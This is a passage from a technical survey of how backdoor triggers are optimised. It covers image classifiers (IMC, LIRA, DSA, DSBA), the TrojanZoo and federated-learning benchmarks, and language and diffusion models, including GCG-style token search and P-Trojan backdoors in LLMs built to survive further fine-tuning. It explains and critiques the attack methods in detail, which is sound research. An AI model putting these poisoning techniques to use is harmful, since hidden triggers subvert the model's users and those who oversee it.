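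Repeating the trigger step helps when retraining weakens the connections that the first trigger used. Suppose a trigger can change two pixels by a total of 1, and the pixels have weights of 1 and 0.8. The first trigger step puts the whole change on the first pixel. If clean images also depend on that pixel, retraining might reduce its weight to 0.5. The unchanged trigger would then contribute only 0.5, but a second trigger step would move the change to the other pixel and raise the contribution to 0.8.

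### Why the weights need to change less

Pang and colleagues also explain the saving geometrically. An ordinary image lies some distance from the boundary of the target class. An attacker who changes only the input has to move it the whole way, while one who changes only the model has to stretch the boundary out to the image. The model then misclassifies clean images that lie inside the resulting bulge. If the trigger covers a fraction $z$ of the distance, the bulge needs only $1-z$ of its original height.

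They treat the bulge as the cap of a sphere in $d$ dimensions and assume that clean images are spread evenly inside it. The volume of a shallow cap is roughly proportional to its height to the power $(d+1)/2$, so the share of the errors that remains is about

$$(1-z)^{(d+1)/2}.$$

With $d=50$, the value in the paper's illustration, a trigger that covers a tenth of the distance removes about 93% of the collateral errors, since $0.9^{25.5}\approx 0.07$.

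To test this, they gave each image its own perturbation instead of a shared trigger, and fixed the confidence the attack had to reach. They measured the change to the input and the damage to the model's accuracy, each as a share of what an attack on the input alone, or on the model alone, would need. On German traffic signs, raising the input's share from 0 to 5% lowered the model's share by more than 48 percentage points. The damage fell, as the argument predicts, but by less than its formula implies. For images with thousands of pixel values, the formula predicts that almost all the damage would disappear. The damage was also small to begin with, since changing the model alone reduced accuracy by an average of 0.27% on the traffic signs and 3.83% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

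The two kinds of change also reinforced each other when both were limited. On images of skin lesions, with each limit set at 20% of the single-attack level, the model's confidence in the target class was about 0.25 when only the input changed, about 0.4 when only the model changed, and above 0.8 when both did. Some gain is expected because the joint attack uses both allowances, but its confidence exceeded the sum of the other two.

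For backdoors with one shared trigger, Pang and colleagues compared TrojanNN with a version that tunes the trigger and model jointly. With triggers of the same size and transparency, the jointly tuned version had a higher ASR, by 39 percentage points in one traffic-sign test. IMC assumes an attacker who supplies the model and later alters its inputs. In this comparison, both attacks also had access to the original training data, which TrojanNN was designed to work without.

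### A different trigger for each input

IMC's backdoor version still produces one pattern for all images. To get a different pattern for each image, an attacker can train a second network, the generator, to produce triggers. The attacker then tunes the generator's weights $\xi$ instead of pixel values, using the chain rule to extend the gradient from the pixels of the triggered image back to $\xi$. After training, the attacker can make a trigger for a new image with a single pass through the generator.

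*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) trained a trigger generator jointly with the target model. The generator took random noise as input, so the triggers varied independently of the image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) used the image itself as the generator's input. They also wanted each trigger to work only on its own image, because most defences of the time looked for a single pattern that worked on all images. Their attacker controls the whole training process and gives the finished model to the victim.

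During training, each image $x$ has a 10% chance of receiving its own trigger $g(x)$ and the target label. It has another 10% chance of receiving the trigger made for a different image, $g(x')$, and keeping its true label. Otherwise it stays clean. The classifier therefore has to learn whether a trigger matches its image. Nguyen and Tran update the classifier and the generator together on the resulting loss plus a diversity loss:

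$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}=\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert}{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert}.$$

If two images differ by 10 and their patterns by 5, this loss is 2. If the patterns differ by only 0.1, the loss is 100. It grows without limit as the patterns become identical.

Without that penalty, the generator can simply produce the same pattern for every image, as it did when Nguyen and Tran removed the diversity loss in a test on CIFAR-10. Images with the same pattern were then labeled with the target class in some training examples and their true class in others. The classifier's accuracy stuck at 10%, the level of random guessing, on both clean and triggered images. When they also removed the examples with mismatched triggers, training succeeded but gave an ordinary backdoor like that of BadNets. An attack can therefore reach a high ASR with a single pattern, unless it requires triggers to be specific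 to their images.

In 2020 tests on three datasets, using both parts gave an attack success rate (ASR) between 99.3% and 99.8%, and clean accuracy matched that of models without a backdoor. When an image carried another image's trigger, the classifier still gave the correct label 88.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.8% on traffic signs.

### Keeping joint training stable

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, used a generator to make the trigger invisible. It adds a faint perturbation $g_\xi(x)$ to the whole image and changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. Below about 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, people typically see no difference. The objective has one minimisation inside another:

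$$\min_\theta\sum_i \alpha\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+g_{\xi^*}(x_i)),t\big),$$

$$\xi^*=\arg\min_{\xi}\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+g_\xi(x_i)),t\big).$$

The second line defines the best generator for the current classifier, and the first defines the best classifier given that the generator will adapt to it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, describes learning a trigger, in general, as a bilevel problem of this kind.

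Doan and colleagues compare the process to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to fool a second network that learns to resist it. The comparison only partly fits, because both of LIRA's networks are trained to lower the loss on triggered images. That shared objective conflicts with accuracy on clean images. If training alternates between the networks too quickly, the loss on triggered images can drop to almost zero while the classifier is still poor on clean ones, and its progress on those then slows or stops.

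LIRA deals with this in two stages. In the first, one copy of the generator makes the triggered images and stays unchanged for a set number of steps, while a second copy accumulates the updates and then replaces it. This was enough on MNIST, but on the other datasets the classifier still fell short on clean images, perhaps because even ordinary training takes several hundred passes through the data there, compared with two or three on MNIST. The second stage therefore freezes the generator and trains only the classifier. The final part of training thus follows the order of a partly tuned attack, although the two networks have already adapted to each other by then.

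Like Nguyen and Tran, Doan and colleagues assume full access to the model during training. In 2021, they reported that their method, LIRA, had a 100% attack success rate on several benchmark datasets. LIRA doesn't need a diversity loss to converge because it doesn't train the classifier to reject mismatched triggers. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) extended this kind of joint training by also giving the generator a target class, so the attacker can choose a different class for each input after training.

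### Choosing where triggered inputs land

Latent Backdoor moves triggered inputs towards the target class in feature space. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) instead moves them towards each other, by minimising the average squared distance between their feature vectors in a batch. *DSA* (Density-aware Sample-specific Attack; Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) moves them to regions of that space where clean images are rare.

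An attacker who only poisons part of the training data can't alternate between updating the trigger and updating the victim's weights. *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (2023) tunes the trigger on a clean pre-trained model instead. DSA, a later attack, also uses a clean model, but combines it with a formula for what an ideal victim would learn from the poisoned data.

Let $\pi(x)$ be the density of clean images at $x$, $\tilde\pi(x)$ the density of triggered images, and $\rho$ the share of the training data that the attacker replaces. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that a clean classifier gives to the target class. A classifier that learns the poisoned data perfectly gives the target class the probability

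$$\tilde\mu(x)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\pi(x)\,\mu(x)+\rho\,\tilde\pi(x)}{(1-\rho)\,\pi(x)+\rho\,\tilde\pi(x)}.$$

Suppose that $\rho$ is 1% and the clean classifier assigns the target class zero probability at $x$. If clean and triggered images are equally dense there, $\tilde\mu$ is 1%. It reaches 50% when triggered images are 99 times as dense as clean ones, and 99% when they are about 10,000 times as dense. An attacker who can add only a few triggered images therefore does best by placing them where clean images are rare.

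The attacker has two losses to minimise, one on clean images $x$ and one on triggered images $\tilde x$:

$$L_1=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\tilde\mu(x)-\mu(x)\big],\qquad L_2=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[1-\tilde\mu(\tilde x)\big].$$

$L_1$ is the unwanted rise in the target class's probability on clean images, and $L_2$ is the expected failure rate of the trigger. Moving triggered images into regions where clean images are rare lowers both, because the backdoor then changes the classifier's output mostly in those regions.

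Both losses depend on the ratio of the two densities, which the attacker has to estimate with another network. Every change to the trigger generator changes the triggered images and makes the estimate out of date, so Wang and colleagues alternate 400 steps on the estimator with 30 on the generator, for 150 cycles. IMC's shortcut of treating the other side as a constant doesn't work here, because the estimator and the generator minimise different losses. Wang and colleagues instead add a correction for how the estimator would respond to each change in the generator. The estimator works on the images themselves, although they refer to feature space in their introduction.

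In the experiments, the generator could change each pixel by at most 4/255. With 0.5% to 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was 97.8% to 100% on four image datasets. A fixed BadNets patch reached 96.1% to 100%, so careful placement added little before any defence. In one CIFAR-10 test, defensive fine-tuning on clean images left DSA with an ASR of 79.4% and BadNets with 0.0%.

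Some of DSA's success may come from ordinary adversarial perturbation. Its full objective includes a small third term that rewards the generator when the clean classifier already assigns a triggered image to the target class, and $L_2$ also favours such images. A generator trained this way might fool even a victim model trained on clean data. Testing the triggers on such a model would separate the effect of perturbation from that of the backdoor, but the main results don't include that control.

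Wang and colleagues also reran LIRA, which took 152 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 162 for DSA. LIRA's ASR was 100% on MNIST and TinyImageNet but 95.2% on CIFAR-10. For traffic signs, they report an ASR of 95.4% but a clean accuracy of only 8.1%, so either that run failed or the accuracy figure is a misprint.

### Trigger tuning inside encoder training

*DSBA* (Dynamic Stealthy Backdoor Attack; Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team, returns to an attacker who controls all of the training. The attack targets an encoder, a network that learns from unlabelled images to turn each image into a feature vector. Other people then build their own classifiers on the encoder that the attacker provides. The attacker has no access to these classifiers and, as in Latent Backdoor, still has to guess a class that one of them will include. They then average the features of three to five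 images of that class to get a target vector $z$.

The inner part of the method trains a generator that makes a perturbation $\delta$ for each image. Its loss has three parts. The first moves the features of the triggered image towards $z$ and keeps the perturbation stable when the image changes slightly, the second preserves the image's appearance, and the third limits the size and roughness of the perturbation. The outer part trains the backdoored encoder $f'$, starting from a clean encoder $f$. Its main loss is

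$$L_{\text{align}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(f'(x+\delta),z)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(f'(x),f(x))\big],$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The first term draws triggered images towards the target vector, and the second keeps the features of clean images as they were.

DSBA also uses a loss that makes the overall distribution of triggered features resemble that of clean features, to avoid defences that look for outliers. DSA does nearly the opposite by moving triggered images away from clean ones. The two aims may be compatible, since DSA measures density among images and DSBA compares features, but neither paper tests them together.

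For the first 100 of the 200 training epochs, or passes through the data, the encoder stays frozen and only the generator is trained. Training then alternates between the two, but the paper gives two different ratios. The main text describes one generator update for every three epochs of encoder training, while the pseudocode has three generator epochs for every encoder epoch. Training takes about 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor, twice as long as BadEncoder, an earlier attack that uses a visible patch.

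Wang and colleagues tested the attack on nine combinations of pre-training and downstream datasets. Its success rate ranged from 93.1% to 99.7%, compared with 71.4% to 87.2% for the best of four other attacks. Clean accuracy stayed within three points of that of a classifier built on a clean encoder.

They also removed one loss at a time, in the setting where the full method reached 99.7% ASR. Without the generator's loss for reaching the target features, ASR fell to 63.6%. Without the encoder's alignment loss, it fell to 51.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 60.3% because that loss also protects clean features. These drops are good evidence that the attack depends on tuning both the generator and the encoder.

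Another of their results doesn't fit the procedure they describe. One of the encoder's losses compares the clean and triggered images through a separate, fixed network, so it depends on the generator and not on the encoder. Removing this loss from the encoder's training should therefore change nothing, but when they removed it, the similarity between clean and triggered images fell from 0.99 to 0.51 (1 means identical). Presumably the actual training also used this loss to update the generator. If so, the inner and outer parts are less separate than in the equations.

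## How much does tuning improve the attack?

The success rates in the papers that introduced these attacks aren't directly comparable, because each team chose its own triggers, datasets and limits on accuracy loss. Pang and colleagues built *TrojanZoo*, a benchmark last revised in 2022, to run attacks under the same conditions. It covers eight attacks, including one with a fixed trigger (BadNets), two with partly tuned triggers (TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor) and one with a jointly tuned trigger (IMC).

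### Eight attacks under the same conditions

For each attack and setting, the team made ten backdoored models, tested each on 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, and averaged the results. They adjusted the amount of optimisation so that no attack lowered clean accuracy by more than three percentage points, since an attack could otherwise achieve a higher ASR by damaging the model's ordinary performance. The standard network was ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, and the attacks normally retrained a clean model instead of training a new one.

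The table shows ASR in four settings. "Faint" means a transparency of 0.8. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The ImageNet subset has larger photographs in ten classes.

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10, faint 3×3 | CIFAR-100, faint 3×3 | ImageNet subset, opaque 3×3 | ImageNet subset, faint 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed | 72.4% | 64.5% | 90.0% | 11.4% |
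| TrojanNN | Partly tuned | 91.5% | 89.8% | 95.2% | 11.6% |
| Latent Backdoor | Partly tuned | 100% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 11.4% |
| IMC | Jointly tuned | 100% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

On CIFAR-10, TrojanNN beat the fixed patch by 19 points, and the other two tuned attacks beat the patch by 28. With the faint trigger on the ImageNet subset, only joint tuning worked. The other three attacks scored about 11%, which is close to chance.

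Pang and colleagues attribute the harder setting to more complex data. The trigger was also smaller relative to the image. A 7×7 patch covers about 0.1% of a photograph that is 224 pixels wide, while a 3×3 patch covers about 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the opaque 3×3 patch covers even less of the photograph and still gave the fixed trigger an ASR of 90%. The small patch and faint pattern together probably gave the first three attacks too weak a signal for the model to learn from during retraining. IMC can strengthen the pattern as the model changes.

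Trigger transparency affected ASR more than trigger size did in the CIFAR-10 tests. Enlarging a faint trigger from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels raised the ASR of most attacks by less than 10%. With a 3×3 trigger, the ASR of most attacks fell sharply once transparency exceeded 0.6, but Latent Backdoor and IMC were almost unaffected.

### Changing only the trigger

The attacks in the table differ in more than their triggers. Latent Backdoor, for example, also trains the weights to match the target class's features, so its lead over BadNets can't all be due to tuning. To isolate the effect of tuning, Pang and colleagues made three versions of BadNets, with fixed, partly tuned and jointly tuned triggers.

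At a transparency of 0.9, the jointly tuned version's ASR was more than 60 points higher than the fixed version's. The choice of strategy had less effect when the trigger was more opaque. This comparison is the best evidence in the benchmark that tuning itself raises ASR, but it covered only one basic attack.

### When a fixed trigger is enough

Tuning helps less when the trigger is opaque, because the fixed version already works well. On CIFAR-10, a fixed, opaque 3×3 version of the BadNets patch reached 94.5%, and the tuned triggers of TrojanNN, Latent Backdoor and IMC all reached 100%. On a set of face photographs with 20 identities, an opaque 25×25 patch reached 85.6% when fixed and between 97.3% and 98.4% when tuned. That is a gain of about 12 to 13 points, compared with 85 for IMC's faint trigger on the ImageNet subset.

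Fixed triggers also score highly in more recent tests. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), BadNets had an ASR of 99.97% before any defence, and an attack labelled "Trojan" had 100%. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) studied attacks with several target classes. On CIFAR-10, fixed triggers that replaced part of the image reached about 90% with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, while blended triggers stayed below 80%. The blended triggers also covered the whole image, so opacity may not be the only reason for the gap.

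An attacker can also improve a faint fixed trigger without computing a gradient for it. Pang and colleagues scattered the nine pixels of the faint 3×3 trigger at random positions. This raised BadNets, which uses a fixed trigger, from 72.4% to 97.6%, a larger gain than TrojanNN's tuning had produced with the compact patch. Scattering also raised TrojanNN to 98.5%, but it lowered Latent Backdoor to 97.6% and IMC, which uses a jointly tuned trigger, to 94.5%, below BadNets.

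They suggest that scattering helps because it gives the attack a larger space to optimise in. That doesn't explain the result for BadNets, which doesn't optimise its trigger, or for IMC, which optimises its trigger the most and did worse. Isolated pixels may be easier for the network to detect, since each contrasts with its surroundings in a different part of the image. Liu and colleagues found the reverse on faces, where TrojanNN did worse with a thin, spread-out watermark than with a compact square. The best shape therefore probably depends on the network and the images.

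An attacker can also vary the trigger's opacity during training. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, found that models trained on a faint trigger usually responded to a stronger version, but models trained on a strong trigger often missed a fainter one. They then trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a mixture of triggers at 100% and 10% opacity. Its lowest ASR across the tested opacities was 92.77%, compared with 10.61% for the best model trained at a single opacity.

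Poisoning more of the data can help too. In *TrojanZoo*, BadNets poisoned 1% of the training data by default. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) set each attack's poisoning rate to the lowest that gave an ASR of about 90%. One of its triggers was a fixed 3×3 patch with a blend ratio of 0.2. If that ratio is the pattern's share of the mixture, as it usually is for blended triggers, the patch was as small and faint as the one that scored 72.4%.

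### How training affects the comparison

The way the attacker mixes clean and triggered images during training can matter as much as tuning. Pang and colleagues compared three methods:

| Attack | Mixed within each batch | Mixed across the dataset | Added as a weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 59.3% | 21.6% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 72.2% | 22.9% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100% | 99.6% | 33.6% |
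| IMC | 100% | 92.0% | 96.5% |

The first method puts a triggered image and its clean version in the same batch, the small group of images used for one training step. The second adds triggered images to the dataset and lets random shuffling distribute them, which is the only option for an attacker who can only poison data. The third multiplies the loss on triggered images by 0.01, so they have little influence on the weights. The paper lists these triggers as opaque, which is probably a misprint, since the scores in the first column are identical to those at transparency 0.8.

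Only IMC did well with the third method, probably because IMC can still improve the trigger when the weights learn the backdoor slowly, whereas the other attacks depend on retraining once they have set their pattern. If so, joint tuning is most useful to an attacker with little influence over the weights, such as a malicious client in federated learning.

Training the backdoored model from scratch instead of retraining a clean one raised TrojanNN from 91.5% to 98.9%, but BadNets only from 72.4% to 76.9%. Latent Backdoor and IMC stayed at 100%.

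### How reliable the ranking is

Pang also led the team that invented IMC, so the benchmark's best attack came from its own designers. That makes the settings they chose for rival attacks more important, though it doesn't invalidate the results. They computed TrojanNN's pattern in 20 steps of size 0.015, and IMC's in 20 steps of about 0.078. If each step moves a pixel by the full step size, as in the projected gradient descent described earlier, TrojanNN could change a pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while IMC could move it from one end of the scale to the other. They also tuned TrojanNN against neurons in the penultimate layer, although Liu and colleagues had obtained their best results from layers further from the output. Better settings might therefore have raised TrojanNN's score.

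The attacks also lowered clean accuracy by different amounts within the three-point limit. When the team retrained clean models on CIFAR-10, IMC and Latent Backdoor both reached 100% ASR, but IMC lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points and Latent Backdoor by only 0.5. BadNets lowered it by 1.3 points. When the team trained from scratch instead, IMC still reached 100% ASR and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

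The benchmark also gives conflicting scores for another of its attacks, which uses the reflection of a second image as the trigger. Its ASR for a faint 3×3 trigger on CIFAR-10 is 52.1% in the main comparison, but 79.2% in four later ones. The other attacks that appear in both the main and later comparisons have the same scores throughout. The reflection attack is 20 points behind BadNets on the first figure and 7 points ahead on the second. The discrepancy doesn't affect the order of the four attacks in the tables above, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences. The paper gives standard deviations for its defence results but not for these ASRs.

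Most of the detailed comparisons use CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and the larger photographs come from subsets with only 10 or 20 classes. The team tested three families of convolutional network and found ResNet the most vulnerable, followed by DenseNet and then VGG, but the choice made little difference to Latent Backdoor and IMC. This suggests that tuning helps more on VGG. They didn't test vision transformers, which have a different architecture.

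### What newer benchmarks found

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison in *BackdoorBench*, with 20 implemented attacks and a main evaluation on four datasets and four architectures, including a vision transformer. They included TrojanNN but neither Latent Backdoor nor IMC, so their results can't confirm the full ranking, but they do show that details of the ranking depend on the set-up. BadNets was especially effective on a VGG network in their tests, whereas Pang and colleagues had found the VGG family least vulnerable. TrojanNN reached a high ASR only when the number of chosen neurons passed a threshold, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that using more neurons usually made the attack worse.

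The clearest recent comparison is in *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which tests attacks on federated learning. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients and started the attack after the global model had converged. Whenever the server selected a malicious client, that client poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in each training batch. The table gives the average ASR over the last 30 of the attack's 300 rounds, with a server that simply averages the updates. A3FL tunes a patch, IBA trains a generator, and the edge-case attack uses rare inputs as triggers without tuning anything. FEMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters, divided among clients by writer.

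| Attack | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| Edge-case | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 60.1% |
| IBA | 100% | 97.6% |

On CIFAR-10 the ranking holds, with both tuned attacks about 40 points ahead of the fixed patch. On FEMNIST, A3FL fell slightly behind the fixed patch and well behind the edge-case attack. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the small greyscale images, which leave less room to optimise a trigger. That explanation can't apply to all tuned attacks, because IBA still reached 97.6% on the same images. The patches were the same size within each dataset, but IBA's generator wasn't limited to that size, so part of its lead may come from having more pixels to change.

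Some of the tuned triggers' success on CIFAR-10 didn't depend on a backdoor. Before the malicious clients poisoned anything, tuned triggers had an ASR of up to 60%, about the same as the fixed patch achieved with its backdoor. Dao and colleagues describe these triggers as universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that fool an unaltered model on many images. Their clean model was only 74% accurate, compared with about 95% for the CIFAR-10 model in *TrojanZoo*, and a weaker model may be easier to fool this way.

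They also found that A3FL's published code mistakenly allowed triggered images to have values from −2 to 2, when valid inputs must lie between 0 and 1. Correcting this made the attack significantly less effective, so earlier results from that code probably overstate the benefit of tuning. Tuning also creates practical difficulties in federated learning. The malicious clients have to share each new trigger, and in IBA they must train the generator until it reaches a set local ASR, which could delay their updates.

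Three of the four people who wrote *BackFed* also helped create IBA, so the winning attack again came from the benchmark's own team. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) provides independent support. It studied decentralised federated learning, in which clients exchange models with their neighbours without a central server. The attacker controlled 15% of the clients. With data spread evenly among the clients, ASR averaged over 13 defences and two image datasets was 57% for IBA, 33% for A3FL and 22% for Neurotoxin, which doesn't tune its trigger but restricts which weights the malicious updates change. With uneven data, the figures rose to 74%, 52% and 35%, respectively.

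These averages combine datasets with very different results. With evenly spread data, the individual results average 79% for IBA and 23% for Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10, but only 35% and 21% on German traffic signs. Bouchiha and colleagues found that simpler fixed-trigger attacks, including BadNets, were generally even less effective, but did not report the figures for those attacks. Every score comes from a system with a defence, so the scores reflect both the strength of the attack and its ability to evade defences.

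Neither federated benchmark tests Latent Backdoor or IMC, so they support the general advantage of tuning but don't confirm the exact order in *TrojanZoo*. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) does test Latent Backdoor's trigger, on a pre-trained image model. That trigger, Gaussian noise and a sinusoidal pattern could all produce a high ASR during poisoning, and a newly tuned trigger stood out only after the model was trained further. Tuning doesn't always help in other kinds of model either. In *TrojanTO* (2025), which attacks control models, a learned trigger beat a handcrafted one by 55.7% to 0% on one task but lost by 36.7% to 61.7% on another.

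## How are triggers tuned for text, diffusion and control models?

Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, but text doesn't allow this. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embedding, but a step against that gradient almost always produces numbers that match no token. *Patronus* (2025), a defence that searches for triggers in language models, also explains that the gradient can't update the trigger words directly because the lookup isn't differentiable.

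### Searching among tokens

One common solution uses the gradient to rank replacements. If $e_w$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_{w'}$ that of a candidate, a first-order Taylor expansion estimates how much the swap would change the loss:

$$\Delta\ell \approx (e_{w'}-e_w)\cdot\nabla_{e_w}\ell.$$

Suppose embeddings have only two entries, the current token is at $(0.2, 0.1)$ and the gradient of the loss is $(-2, 1)$. A descent step of size 0.1 leads to $(0.4, 0)$, where there is no token. The nearest token is A, at $(0.6, 0.3)$, and a second token, B, is at $(0.3, -0.5)$. Rounding to the nearest token would pick A, but the estimated change in the loss is $-0.6$ for A and $-0.8$ for B, so B looks better.

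A single gradient gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. Without it, testing every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary would take 50,000 runs of the model per position. A five-token trigger, the length of TrojanNN's text trigger if each word is one token, has about $3\times10^{23}$ possible combinations. Because the estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, it can be inaccurate when tokens are far apart. Search methods therefore use it only to make a shortlist of swaps, then run the model on each and keep the best. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists two such methods, AutoPrompt and its extension Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), among the ways to optimise triggers.

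The other common solution replaces the choice of a token with a weighted mix. The attacker gives each candidate $i$ a probability $q_i$ and computes

$$\beta_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log q_i+G_i)/T\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big((\log q_k+G_k)/T\big)},\qquad e'=\sum_i\beta_i\,e_i.$$

The model receives the blended embedding $e'$, which varies smoothly with the probabilities, so the attacker can adjust them using gradients. The $G_i$ are random numbers drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which give candidate $i$ the largest weight in the blend with probability $q_i$. The temperature $T$ controls how close the blend is to a single candidate. With two candidates at 0.7 and 0.3, and ignoring the random numbers, the first has a weight of 0.7 at $T=1$, 0.84 at $T=0.5$ and more than 0.999 at $T=0.1$. No text can produce a blend, so a trigger that works as one may work less well when the attacker inserts real tokens.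 Lowering the temperature narrows the gap between the blend and real tokens but makes the gradients less useful.

An attacker who controls the weights can also avoid the search by tuning an embedding freely and storing the result as the embedding of a rare word.

### BadPrompt: choosing among candidate triggers

*BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used the weighted mix to attack prompt tuning. Prompt tuning adapts a language model by training a few vectors that accompany the input, often with very little data. The attacker is a service provider who does this training for a customer. The datasets had only 16 training examples per class, so a few poisoned examples could easily ruin clean accuracy.

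The attacker first builds a list of candidate triggers. They train a clean model, draw random combinations of tokens from training sentences in the target class, and keep the roughly 20 that the clean model assigns to that class with the highest probability. They then drop the candidates whose internal representations are most similar to the average for other classes, because these triggers might make the model mislabel clean sentences.

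Cai and colleagues then wanted to match each sentence with the trigger that suits it best. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of trigger $i$, $e_j$ for that of sentence $j$, and $[e_i;e_j]$ for the two joined end to end. The probability of choosing trigger $i$ is

$$q_i^{(j)}=\frac{\exp\big([e_i;e_j]\cdot u\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big([e_k;e_j]\cdot u\big)},$$

where $u$ is a vector that the attacker trains together with the model, through the weighted mix.

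This formula can't choose triggers to suit each sentence, which was its purpose. If we split $u$ into the part that multiplies the trigger and the part that multiplies the sentence, the sentence contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every term of the denominator. That factor cancels, so the trigger probabilities are the same for every sentence. Different sentences still get different triggers, but only because the triggers are drawn at random. Unless the code computes the score differently, the method learns which triggers work best overall.

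Learning the choice did help. The table averages the results over five classification datasets, for two methods of prompt tuning called DART and P-tuning.

| Version | DART, clean accuracy | DART, ASR | P-tuning, clean accuracy | P-tuning, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 85.2% | 80.8% | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Top-ranked candidate | 84.3% | 87.1% | 83.4% | 85.8% |
| Learned choice, no candidates dropped | 81.0% | 81.8% | 80.9% | 88.4% |
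| Full method | 89.1% | 95.1% | 88.5% | 96.2% |

The learned choice raised ASR by 8 to 10 points over always using the top-ranked candidate. Dropping the confusing candidates, which involves no gradient search, contributed about as much. With DART, the gain from learning ranged from 0.1 points on one set of film reviews to 25.1 on another.

With only two poisoned examples, the full method's ASR was above 97% on three of the datasets. Two rival attacks, including one that tunes the embedding of a single trigger word, had even higher ASRs. But their clean accuracy was only about 50% on datasets with two classes, which is no better than guessing, and a model that always predicts the target class would have an ASR of 100%. Some of BadPrompt's success may also not depend on the backdoor, because it selects words that a clean model already associates with the target class. Cai and colleagues tested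 only one language model, RoBERTa-large, and only on classification.

### Tuned and fixed triggers in large language models

Direct comparisons of tuned and fixed triggers in today's much larger language models appear to be scarce. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, provide one. They tuned the trigger to survive later training, not to raise the initial ASR. Their method, P-Trojan, appends a trigger $\tau$ to the prompt and searches for the tokens that maximise

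$$\cos(G_b, G_c)=\frac{G_b\cdot G_c}{\lVert G_b\rVert\,\lVert G_c\rVert},$$

where $G_b$ is the gradient of the loss on triggered prompts and $G_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean ones. If the two point in similar directions, a training step that improves the model's clean answers should also strengthen the backdoor. Cui and colleagues measure the gradients at the output of the final layer, which has far fewer values than the model has weights. The trigger is partly tuned, like TrojanNN's.

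The search follows the ranking approach. At the most influential positions in the trigger, it shortlists the tokens with the largest gradients, tries random combinations of them and keeps the combination with the best measured similarity. The published pseudocode ranks tokens by the size of the gradient regardless of sign, so some shortlisted tokens should make the trigger worse. The final measurement can reject these tokens, but they still take up places on the shortlist.

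In a test on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, a fixed trigger and a tuned one both started with an ASR of 100%. Their gradient similarities were 0.20 and 0.60, respectively. After further training on clean examples of the same task, the fixed trigger's ASR fell to 70%, while the tuned trigger's stayed at 100%. Two triggers are too few to establish that gradient similarity caused the difference. Cui and colleagues also report broader tests on the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 model families, in which P-Trojan's ASR after later training was two to four times that of earlier methods.

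The initial tie is unsurprising, because fixed triggers already work very well in these models. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes an earlier attack whose trigger has several parts that must all be present. The attack reached an ASR of 100% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model with 3% of the training data poisoned. In images, tuning helped most when the trigger was faint, but a token is either in the text or not, so even an arbitrary rare word resembles an opaque patch. Tuning has more room to help with other aims, such as surviving later training or working with very few examples.

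*GREAT* (2025) attacks models during reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training. Its triggers are phrases that each represent a cluster of similar ones. It compares them with a single rare token, a single natural phrase drawn at random, and random sets of 100 or 2,000 phrases, the numbers that GREAT uses at poisoning rates of 1% and 10%. Matching the numbers separates the effect of choosing phrases well from the effect of having many, but the comparison is more about phrase selection than gradient tuning.

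### Image generators

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. A backdoored model works normally on ordinary noise, but produces an image chosen by the attacker when the noise contains the trigger. The attack has a target image instead of a target class, and its ASR is the share of generated images that closely match the target.

Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, noticed that some arbitrary triggers made the backdoor easier to train than others. They reasoned that a trigger works best if the clean model already drifts towards the target image when it starts from triggered noise, because training then has less to change. Write $x^*$ for the target image, $\epsilon$ for random noise and $\delta$ for the trigger. They minimise

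$$L(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{k,\epsilon}\big\lVert a_k\,x^*+b_k\,\epsilon-M_\theta(\epsilon+\delta,\,k)\big\rVert^2.$$

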